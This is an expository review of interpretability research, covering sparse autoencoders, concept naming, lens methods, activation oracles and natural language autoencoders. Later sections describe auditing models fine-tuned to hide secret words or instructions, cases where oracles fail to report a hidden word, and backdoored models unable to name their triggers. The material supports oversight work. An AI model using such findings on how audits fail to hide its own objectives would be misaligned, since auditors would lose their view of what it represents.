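Training produces a long list of numbered features. To find out what feature 4,812 means, the engineer looks at the images where its value is highest and writes down what they have in common. A large dictionary has more than 100,000 features, so researchers usually give this job to a language model. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual procedure for text. The language model reads some passages where the feature's value is high and some where it is low, then proposes a concept that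 only the high-value passages share. A language model can then label more passages for that concept. The more closely these labels agree with the feature's values, the better the name fits.

The autoencoder learns features without labels, but their names are limited to the vocabulary of the person or model naming them. A naming model that doesn't recognise wheelchairs may describe feature 4,812 as "seated people". The feature may also match no ordinary category. If the images that activate it most strongly all show wheelchairs, the engineer will call it "wheelchair", although it may respond almost as strongly to pushchairs and shopping trolleys.

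Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, measured how closely autoencoder features match a simple human category, the first letter of a word. In 36 autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, they took, for each letter, the most selective feature that was active on 70% of the tokens starting with it. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter. One feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it responded to something more like "b near the start". A written rule for this feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, where 1 is perfect. A feature's description can therefore score well on a reasonable test and still be wrong for a large share of inputs.

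### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders have performed worse than simpler methods in several large tests, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give research on them lower priority. Peng and colleagues accept the test results but argue that they cover only tasks in which the researcher starts with a concept and wants to use it. They think autoencoders are most useful when the researcher doesn't yet know which concept she needs.

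They respond mainly to two sets of negative results. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used the features of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. This remained true when examples were scarce, one answer was much more common than the other, or some labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts with Gemma-2-2B. Four simpler methods, including an ordinary probe and asking a language model directly, detected the concepts better than the autoencoder. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making the model write about a chosen concept.

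Later work on known concepts has had mixed results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language. Editing the activations directly scored 84.5, and a similar edit through an autoencoder scored 42.3, although the two edits used different layers. Peng and colleagues mention some newer positive results, especially where cost matters.

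A plausible explanation for the losses in detection is that the encoder computes the features from the activation, so they can't contain more information than the activation, and in practice they contain less. An engineer who wants to detect wheelchairs and has labelled examples should therefore train a supervised probe on the activations.

But the engineer can't train a "wheelchair" probe if she doesn't suspect that wheelchairs matter. This is what Peng and colleagues mean by an unknown concept. She knows what a wheelchair is, but not that it is the answer to her question. An autoencoder gives her a long but finite list of candidates. She can rank them by how well they predict the braking that "person", "chair" and "bicycle" leave unexplained, then look at the images for the top twenty.

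Peng and colleagues cite a discovery about how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The model's first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its second ended in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to examine the features active just after the first line. They found one for words that rhyme with "it" and one for "rabbit", which suggested that the model had chosen the rhyme before starting the second line. Interventions on the features confirmed this. When the same researchers gave the model the sum 36 + 59, they found one feature for a last digit of 5 and another for adding roughly 40 and roughly 50, which together lead to 95. A concept list written beforehand would probably not have included "roughly 40 plus roughly 50".

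*BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for kinds of text on which one language model does better than another. Its autoencoder receives a vector for each word in context, joined to the probabilities that the language models gave that word, so a feature can combine a type of text with a difference in performance. Peng and colleagues report that the method found OLMo2-13B, which has about 13 billion parameters, to be better than the 7-billion-parameter version at archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". A benchmark with predefined categories would probably not have had one for archaic spellings.

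These examples show that autoencoders can find surprising concepts, but not how often the method works, because Peng and colleagues chose the examples as successes. Searching so many candidates also produces accidental matches. If the engineer tests 32,768 features and accepts any result with a 5% probability of arising by chance, about 1,640 irrelevant features will pass.

Peng and colleagues have a good answer to this problem. Once a feature has suggested a concept, the researcher can label new data for that concept and test it without the autoencoder. In one project they describe, features suggested which properties of news headlines attract readers. Anyone can check a suggestion by marking which other headlines have the property and comparing their readership with that of headlines without it. An unreliable feature does less harm here than in a monitor, because this check should expose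 a wrong suggestion.

But the check can't reveal a concept that the autoencoder missed. If no feature responds to wheelchairs, the engineer's top twenty may include features for wet roads, shop fronts and cyclists, and all twenty may pass the test on new recordings. The case for using autoencoders to find unknown concepts therefore depends on how much their dictionaries cover.

### Why a rare concept may get no feature

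In the earlier example, a "wheelchair" direction lowered the sparsity penalty by 0.8λ for each image with a wheelchair. If one image in 1,000 contains a wheelchair, the average reduction is 0.0008λ per image. Suppose the dictionary has room for only one more feature, and a direction for wet tarmac would lower the penalty by 0.1λ in one image out of ten. Its average reduction would be 0.01λ per image, more than twelve times as large. The dictionary would include wet tarmac rather than wheelchairs, even if wheelchairs matter far more to the vehicle's decisions, because the loss measures how accurately and sparsely the dictionary reconstructs the activations, not how the network uses them.

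Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a more general result. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions from one large, fixed set, which they call atomic features. Under some further conditions, a good autoencoder with m features is certain to recover atomic feature i if

p_i ≥ C × T(m)

where p_i is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features rarer than the m-th most common, and C is a constant. Suppose T(m) is 0.02 and C is 1. The guarantee then covers features active on at least 2% of inputs, so it doesn't cover wheelchairs at 0.1%. A larger dictionary reduces T(m) and extends the guarantee to rarer features. A feature outside the guarantee may still appear in the dictionary, and in simulations the researchers recovered many more than the theorem promises.

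Sampling specialised data or changing the training objective has also improved access to rare concepts in work cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues. But the engineer would already have to suspect that wheelchairs matter to collect extra images of them. She could again turn to the recordings in which her current explanation predicts the braking badly, whatever they show.

### Would a second autoencoder find the same features?

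An autoencoder starts with random weights. If dictionaries were complete lists of a network's concepts, those starting weights should make little difference to the features learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same text in the same order. They differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights.

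The researchers then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximise the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when they matched by encoder weights and by decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. Only 42% of the features were shared. For larger autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

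Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds on the small model, about 35% of an average autoencoder's features still had no match in any of the other eight. The rarest features were the least likely to have matches, although some common ones also had none. Autoencoders shared more features when they had smaller dictionaries, trained for longer, or used a sparsity term instead of Top-K.

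An unmatched feature isn't necessarily a missing concept, because another autoencoder may divide the same material differently, for instance with one broad feature in place of three narrow ones. But some unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (0.865 out of 1). Its closest partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer, often foreign words. A researcher with only the second autoencoder might never have learned that the model has a pattern for such citations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

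Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found more stability when they changed the size of the dictionary. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they trained autoencoders on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components.

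These results can be reconciled by considering how common the features are. A dictionary of 4,096 features has room mainly for common ones, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that more common features were more likely to persist. Paulo and Belrose found most of the disagreement in large dictionaries, which contain many rare features. The engineer can therefore expect two autoencoders to agree about people and cars more often than about wheelchairs. She should train several and look at the features that only one found, since a missing concept may be among them.

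### A class the autoencoder never saw

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the training data contain no examples of a concept. They used Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes, and took activations from the image network DINOv3. They removed every photograph of a tench, a kind of fish, from the autoencoder's training data. They then put the tench photographs back and searched for a combination of features that were all active on tenches and rarely all active on anything else.

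They measured success by F1, which combines precision (the share of detected images that really show a tench) with recall (the share of tench images detected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the training data included tenches, a single feature in a Top-K autoencoder had an F1 of 0.98. Without tenches, the best combination of features reached 0.80. For autoencoders with a sparsity term, the best score fell from 0.87 to 0.74. The combination that scored 0.74 had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61, so it was usually right when it detected a tench but missed 39% of them.

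Features learned from other classes can therefore cover much of an unfamiliar one, just as features for seats, spoked wheels and people might all be active on a man in a wheelchair. But this experiment doesn't show that anyone would have discovered the tench class without labels, because Zhang and colleagues used the tench labels to choose which features to combine. Someone without those labels would have seen several features with other meanings and no obvious reason to combine them. The tench was also the easiest of the ten classes for a linear classifier to separate in DINOv3's activations, so features from other classes might cover a less distinctive class less well.

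Even for classes in the training data, the features were less informative than the activations. On Imagenette, a supervised linear classifier reached an F1 of about 0.998, while the best feature combinations reached 0.897 with Top-K and 0.752 with a sparsity term. Zhang and colleagues say that the two methods did not receive the same supervision, and the classifier was scored on the images it was fitted to. The exact size of the gap therefore means little, but its direction agrees with the earlier results on known concepts.

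### Blind spots of image generators

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for things that image generators draw too rarely or too often. They took 10,000 real images with captions and had four generators draw a new image from each caption. They ran all the images through another network, DINOv2, and broke down its activations with an autoencoder of 32,000 features. To make the features depend less on the random seed, they required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations.

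For each feature k, they compared its average value in the generated images with its average in the real ones:

δ(k) = 1 / (1 + exp(average in real images − average in generated images))

A δ of 0.5 means that the averages are equal. The researchers call a concept exaggerated if δ is above 0.9 and suppressed if δ is below 0.1, which happens when the average in the generated images is lower by more than about 2.2.

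The generators suppressed concepts such as bird feeders and DVD discs, and exaggerated others such as wood textures and palm trees. All four failed to reproduce plain white areas on documents, even when the caption specified them. Only one generator, Kandinsky, left out pans. The pattern of differences was similar for the two versions of Stable Diffusion (correlation 0.82), but less similar between the older version and the other two generators (0.41 and 0.46).

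Nobody had listed "white space on a document" before the search, and a list of objects would be unlikely to include it. This is good evidence that the method can find a failure nobody specified, although people still had to look at the images and name it. Some differences may also come from captions that omit part of the original picture, since a generator can't be expected to draw a palm tree that its caption doesn't mention.

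The method can't find a blind spot that DINOv2 and the autoencoder both represent badly. Bohacek and colleagues add that 10,000 images may be too few for the rarest concepts. Rare concepts tended to show the largest differences between real and generated images, but a dictionary is least reliable for them.

### Robot failures with names chosen in advance

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The researchers trained autoencoders on the networks' activations without labels. But they named the resulting features using a list of concepts they had fixed before examining any activation, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next".

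The researchers named a feature after a concept if the concept was true nearly every time the feature was active and the feature was active for enough of the concept's occurrences. If several concepts qualified, they chose the one for which the feature was active in the largest share of its occurrences. They then checked the name on new attempts by the robot, where it had to be right at least 90% of the time. Features that matched no concept on the list stayed unnamed and were not used in the explanations.

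The named features made a useful monitor for failures. Suppose a gripper closes just short of a bowl. An observer can't tell whether the network misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while the one for "gripper near bowl" is not, the monitor reports an early decision to close. On one network, π0.5, the named features detected failures in simulation with an AUC of 0.991 and raised false alarms on 3% of successful attempts, compared with 0.988 and 6% for the full activations.

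The researchers also held single features at a high value while the robot moved. In another network, OpenVLA, this pushed the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movement concepts. In π0.5, it pushed the arm in the opposite direction, even though the names had correctly predicted when the features were active. A name based on when a feature is active may therefore be a poor guide to its effect.

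Explaining the failures was much harder than detecting them. The monitor's written notes gave the right category for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures (31%) and about a third of π0.5 failures. A simple rule applied to the same record of active concepts did about as well. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the poor result to which stages of the task their concepts cover. The networks may have had features for the real causes of some failures, but the monitor could not report a cause that was missing from its list of concepts.

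### Bottlenecks built from discovered features

A concept bottleneck model normally needs a list of concepts before training. In *Discover-then-Name* (2024), Rao, Mahajan and colleagues instead began by training an autoencoder on CLIP's activations for a large collection of images. They then named the features and trained linear classifiers on the feature values. They used the same features for several classification tasks, so nobody had to propose concepts for each task.

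The features were simple to name because CLIP places images and words in the same space. Out of the 20,000 most frequent English words, the program chose the one whose CLIP vector was closest to each feature's direction. Some names were surprisingly abstract. For example, the feature named "asleep" responded to sleeping animals of different species.

Nobody had to list "asleep" as relevant to a task, but the method could only use that name because it was in the vocabulary of 20,000 words. Each feature gets the closest word in the vocabulary, even if none is close, and a single word can't express "wheelchair without a person in it". Rao and colleagues asked people to judge the images that most strongly activated a sample of features. These sets of images were more consistent than those for CLIP's own neurons. Features that were less similar to their assigned words had less consistent images,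 so a low similarity is a useful warning that a feature's images may be inconsistent.

*AnyBottle* (October 2026) keeps far fewer features. It adds concepts where the bottleneck's predictions differ from those of an unrestricted classifier. In each round, it narrows the search to parts of the input that the unrestricted classifier relies on and the current concepts don't cover. On Imagenette, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which helped the bottleneck recognise chainsaws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls. Nobody had listed either concept, although both classifiers trained on images with class labels.

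The final list for Imagenette had only 34 concepts. On five of the six image datasets, the lists were 16 to 60 times shorter than the set of active features in a classifier that could use the whole dictionary. Features are named only after the list is chosen, so only a few dozen may need names. This makes slower, more careful naming practical, for instance with an AI agent that edits images to test whether a feature responds to a colour or a shape. The paper still recommends that a person check the names. It also warns that the bottleneck copies the unrestricted classifier's mistakes, including any reliance on misleading cues.

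*AnyBottle* needed 447 concepts for ISIC-7, the hardest image dataset, which contains seven kinds of skin lesion. That is too many to read through comfortably. With a dictionary trained only on general web images, the bottleneck was 12.4 percentage points less accurate than the unrestricted classifier. The researchers then trained the autoencoder further on the skin images, so that its rebuilt activations would lead the classifier to the same predictions, and the gap shrank to 2.2 points. *AnyBottle* can only select concepts that are in its dictionary, and the general dictionary had evidently failed to capture much of what the classifier used.

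## Can a model's internal state be described in free text?

A sparse autoencoder finds a direction in a model's activations, and someone then has to name it. Language models may allow a more direct approach, because they already turn activations into words. Some researchers read off the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce. Others train a second language model, called an activation verbaliser, to describe the activation in ordinary sentences. A verbaliser is not limited to a list of concepts, but a fluent description can still be wrong or leave out the property that matters.

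### One token at a time

In its last step, a language model multiplies the final-layer activation by a table, W_U, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U to activations from earlier layers too. The results there are often meaningless, because the network doesn't encode information in the same way at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for this difference with the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ they computed

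J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The derivative measures how a tiny change in the activation at layer ℓ and token t alters the final-layer activation at the same token or a later one, t′. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. A single prompt would mix the model's general readiness to say a word with the particular use it makes of that word in the prompt, and averaging keeps mainly the general readiness. To read an activation h_ℓ, the lens computes

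scores = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before its last step. The result is a ranking of the tokens that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the model was given a raw protein sequence, the lens showed the protein's biological function. Nobody had to guess these concepts in advance or label examples of them. In roughly the first third of the layers, however, the readouts are mostly noise.

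The vocabulary is still a fixed list of single tokens, although nobody chose them as explanations. If the vocabulary splits "wheelchair" into "wheel" and "chair", the lens might show "wheel" and leave the reader to guess between a wheelchair and a wheelbarrow.

### Phrases from a list or from the model

Gurnee and colleagues also extended the lens to longer phrases. One extension, Template Lens, stores a direction for each phrase on a predefined list. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, measured how much such a list misses. They wrote 2,400 incomplete sentences, each of which requires an intermediate concept that the sentence doesn't name. To complete one of them, the model has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model should represent "black hole" as an intermediate step.

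The original list of 12,800 phrases contained only 10.8% of the intermediate concepts. Gong and colleagues tripled it to 38,400, which raised the coverage to 25.7%. Success also requires a good score for the right phrase, so

share of successes = coverage × share of covered concepts ranked in the top ten

For Llama-3.1-8B, the method succeeded on about 20% of the sentences (0.257 × 0.774 ≈ 0.199). The concept wasn't on the list for about 74% of the sentences, and the method ranked a listed concept too low for only about 6%. When the researchers added the right concept to the list for every sentence, success across five models rose from 20–24% to 68–81%. The match had to be exact, so a list that contained only a synonym counted as lacking the concept, which makes the coverage look somewhat worse than it is.

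The paper's own method, Concept Lens, generates a new list of candidate concepts for each prompt. It takes high-ranking tokens from a lens, such as "black", and has the model complete them in the context of the prompt. It then puts each completed phrase into a fixed, neutral text, records the resulting activations, and compares them with the activation under study. With the Jacobian lens, this method ranked the right concept in the top ten for 36.6% of the sentences on average, compared with 21.7% for Template Lens. With a variant of the lens that reads early layers better, the figure was 54.5%. Missing concepts were again the main obstacle, since adding the right concept to the list raised success to at least 80%.

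Concept Lens has access to the prompt, so it might infer the concept from the text rather than the activation. On one of the five models, candidates proposed from the text alone included the right concept more often than candidates based on the lens. But the scoring does depend on the activation. When Gong and colleagues kept the same candidates but used the activation from a different sentence, the share of right concepts in the top ten candidates fell from 71% to 1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

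These percentages also come from generous scoring, because a concept counted as found if it reached the top ten at any of 26 to 52 layers, depending on the model. A person who doesn't know the answer can't tell which layer to trust. At one fixed layer of Qwen3.6-27B, Concept Lens found at most 2.8% of the concepts, and Oracle Lens, which trains a separate model to write free phrases, found 2.2%. The researchers explain that this layer comes just before those where concepts become readable.

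A generated list can still contain phrases that few people would think of. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to both a consistent puzzle and a contradictory one, but for the contradictory puzzle the readout favoured "contradiction between the statements".

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a verbaliser that answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by further training copies of the models they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt gives a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Near the start of the oracle's computation, the method adds one activation from the target model at each placeholder:

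h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder and v is the activation taken from the target model. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 2). The method keeps only the direction of v, (0, 1), stretches it to length 5 and adds the result to h, so h′ is (3, 9). This rescaling lets the oracle accept activations of very different sizes.

The oracle then learns from about a million examples with known answers, which come from three kinds of task:

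- questions about an instruction that the target model received, for example to behave like a pirate
- yes-or-no questions from seven existing labelled datasets, on topics such as sentiment and whether a statement is true
- predicting up to 20 tokens of the text just before or after the activations, which needs no human labels

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to hide information, although the oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models. In a game called Taboo, each of 20 target models gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For models that follow an encoded secret instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

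They also taught models facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle the activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The open models' oracles got about 14% of the facts right, compared with 5% for a version without oracle training. The fine-tuned models themselves got over 80% right when asked directly. So an oracle can report information that appears in neither its prompt nor its training labels, but it often misses facts the target model has learned.

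The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. Researchers at Anthropic trained similar oracles and found that rewording a question changed the scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. Karvonen and colleagues also report that their oracles, which were not trained to express uncertainty, often guessed wrong.

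### An oracle that stops reporting a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the activations of the fine-tuned model being audited can make it worse at uncovering the information the auditor wants. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained an oracle on each copy.

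The clearest results come from models that gave hints and had been trained only on the game. An oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word in 94% of cases. That fell to 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different hidden word, and to 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same hidden word. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" still favoured "moon", and vice versa.

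The oracle still contained the information, since a linear probe on its own activations could identify the hidden word far better than chance. Removing the oracle's extra training from layers 18 to 23 also restored much of the right word's probability. A plausible explanation is that "leaf" was in the background of every training activation but almost never part of a correct answer, so training rewarded the oracle for ignoring it.

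The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, and the experiment covers only one base model and five artificial secrets. The result still gives auditors a reason to prefer an oracle trained on the original model, or at least to compare the two oracles. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the target model doesn't represent it.

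### Training on reconstruction

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) argue that all these approaches are restricted in one of two ways. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders describe an activation as a weighted sum of entries from a fixed vocabulary of tokens or features. Oracles produce free text, but researchers can train them only where they already know something about what the activation contains. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) make the same argument and add that an oracle's training limits what it can reliably report.

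The argument is slightly too strong for the oracle's third training task, predicting nearby tokens, because the right answers are already in the text. But those answers are about the text around an activation, and the activation may contain much that the text doesn't mention.

A natural language autoencoder tries to avoid both restrictions by judging a description on whether another model can rebuild the activation from it. It works as follows:

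1. The target model processes some text, and the method takes the activation h at one token in a middle or late layer, scaled to length one.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the target model, receives h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads only the description and outputs an estimate ĥ.
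4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of |h − ĥ|².

The reconstructor can learn by gradient descent because its output changes smoothly with its weights, but the verbaliser outputs separate words, so it needs reinforcement learning. In the publicly released versions, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely. A penalty limits how far the verbaliser moves from its starting point.

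Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of ĥ) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The text may omit a property that decides the model's answer but changes the activation only slightly, as a sparse autoencoder may. An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that the text contains 70% of what matters to the model's behaviour. Some information may also be hard to put into words. The researchers give the example of a model with an implanted backdoor, which may be unable to name its own trigger.

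### What the warm start brings back

The reconstruction loss does not require readable English. In early runs that began with plain copies of the target model, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both models a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 write a summary of each. The verbaliser then learns to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

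The summaries are a kind of label, although a language model writes them. The researchers ask Claude for the four or five features that a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the point where the text is cut off. They also suggest types of feature, such as grammar, style, genre and the direction of an argument, and say that their instructions are deliberately leading. Claude sees only the text, so the verbaliser begins by imitating Claude's guesses about what the activation should contain.

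The researchers accept that this adds unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings survived the later training, and some of their content may have survived too. On a classification test, reinforcement learning raised the score of the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 only from 83% to 86%, so after the warm start the descriptions already contained most of what the test measured. Gains on some other tests were larger.

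A verbaliser also tends to continue text plausibly, as language models do. Gong and colleagues cite earlier work on a simpler method in which familiar word associations overrode the information in the activation. If an activation suggests a sick person at home, a verbaliser may mention a bed only because beds are common in such stories.

There is good evidence that descriptions reflect more than the verbalisers' habits. Blasi Núñez and colleagues added and subtracted activations for single words, as in king − man + woman, and gave the result to the publicly released verbalisers. At the most informative token, the descriptions named the expected fourth word (here, "queen") 80–87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word. Word association could explain some of this, since "woman" might suggest "queen", but even in cases where the third word's activation alone never produced the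 fourth word, the combination did so 77–82% of the time.

The two models also don't seem to have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor must rely mostly on the text's ordinary meaning.

### The model that answered in Russian

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had taken the user for a non-native speaker whose first language was Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to have triggered the switch, because the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with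 "champagne".

The researchers then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the eventual answer, starting long before the model began to write, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. A verbaliser that mentioned foreign languages at random would not produce this pattern.

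This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, in which someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for slight signs of the user's "real" language. They later found training data that matched this description.

Finding the faulty data strongly supports their hypothesis, because they had described it before they saw it. Retraining the model without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the switching. Five conversations are also too few to show how often descriptions point to the right cause.

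A probe would have helped only after someone suspected that the model had made an assumption about the user's native language, and the researchers doubt they would have thought to ask an oracle a question that revealed it. They also consider an unprompted mention of Russian stronger evidence than a "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?", because an oracle can guess from the question.

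### Right themes and wrong details

Descriptions often contain confabulations, which are specific false claims. When the prompt was only the beginning of a poem about a man and a carrot, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions of many activations into individual claims and check them against the original texts.

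Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations. False claims were usually still related to the subject. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a real historical source that the text did not mention. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, while the FVE and most other measures of information improved. This is surprising at first, because a false claim should make the activation harder to reconstruct. The researchers tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but among false claims, deleting one related to the subject did more damage than deleting an unrelated one.

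A false claim about a related topic can therefore help the reconstructor. If a description names the wrong king from the right Korean dynasty, the name still moves the estimate towards Korean history, so training does little to remove it. This is one possible explanation for the flat rate. The deletion results were too noisy to show whether any single claim is true.

A reader can catch such errors in claims about the text by checking the text. She can't check a claim that the model "suspects" or "plans" something this way, and nobody knows whether these claims are more or less accurate than claims about the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, Anthropic says its researchers read descriptions for themes and try to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them.

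That advice suits the language-switching case, where the important fact was a recurring theme. It helps less when a specific detail matters, such as which of two similar medicines a model's activation represents. Reading many tokens for recurring themes also takes a lot of compute, since the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. The researchers consider it impractical to run it on every token in a conversation of more than about 10,000 tokens.

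### When a list of answers is better

An auditor who already has a set of possible answers can avoid free text. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared the two approaches on the Taboo game, with 20 secret words and four oracles. In the free-text version, the oracle wrote its answer. In the other version, they calculated how probable each of the 20 words was as the oracle's answer and chose the most probable one. They used 6,000 samples for each method and oracle.

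They also compared ways to estimate how confident the oracle should be. For free text, one way was to ask it the same question 20 times and count how often the most common answer came up, and another was to ask it to state its confidence as a number. For the list, they used the chosen word's share of the total probability of all 20 words. The AUCs in the table measure how well each estimate separates right answers from wrong ones.

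| Target model | Correct in free text | Correct from the list | AUC, agreement of 20 answers | AUC, stated number | AUC, share within the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.96 |

The list gave higher accuracy than free text for every oracle, and more than doubled it for two of them. Almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words on the list, because the oracle wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing instead. In a third to a half of these cases, the right word was still the most probable of the 20.

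Suppose the right word is "moon", and an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.40, "moon" 0.10, "gold" 0.02 and the other 18 candidates 0.03 in total. In free text, it will most likely write "secret", a generic answer, even though it has information about the right word. If it must choose from the list of 20 candidates, which excludes "secret", the probability of "moon" rises to 0.10/0.15 ≈ 67%. Part of the list's advantage is that it rules out answers such as "password", which an auditor would recognise as useless anyway.

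The oracle's stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether its answer was correct. It was nearly always high, and for Qwen3.6-27B it was higher on average when the answer was wrong. Agreement among repeated answers was much more informative, but with the default settings it differed from the actual accuracy by about 6 to 18 percentage points on average.

The study always put the right word on the list, but an auditor can't be sure of doing so. If "moon" were missing in the example, "gold" might win with 0.02/0.05 = 40%, although its probability before rescaling is only 0.02. The method again relies on the closed-world assumption that the right answer is on the list. A low total probability for the candidates, here 0.05, isn't a reliable sign that the right word is missing. The total was only 0.15 even with the right word on the list, because "secret" had taken so much of the probability.

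Torrielli and colleagues accept that the case without a list is the most important one for auditing, since an auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't know what it is. They recommend ranking free-text answers by agreement and checking the most consistent ones by hand. The exact figures may not apply to other oracles or to hidden objectives, because all four oracles came from the same training recipe and a secret word is much simpler than an objective.

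An auditor can use free text to find candidates and then a list to compare them. Concept Lens works this way. So did the investigation of the language switching, where descriptions first suggested Russian and the researchers then counted mentions of several languages. The auditor should also add plausible alternatives that the descriptions did not mention, because a list made only from the verbaliser's suggestions will leave out anything the verbaliser missed. If the leading candidate changes whenever she adds a few new ones, the right answer may still not be on the list.

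## How can an explanation be tested where no labels exist?

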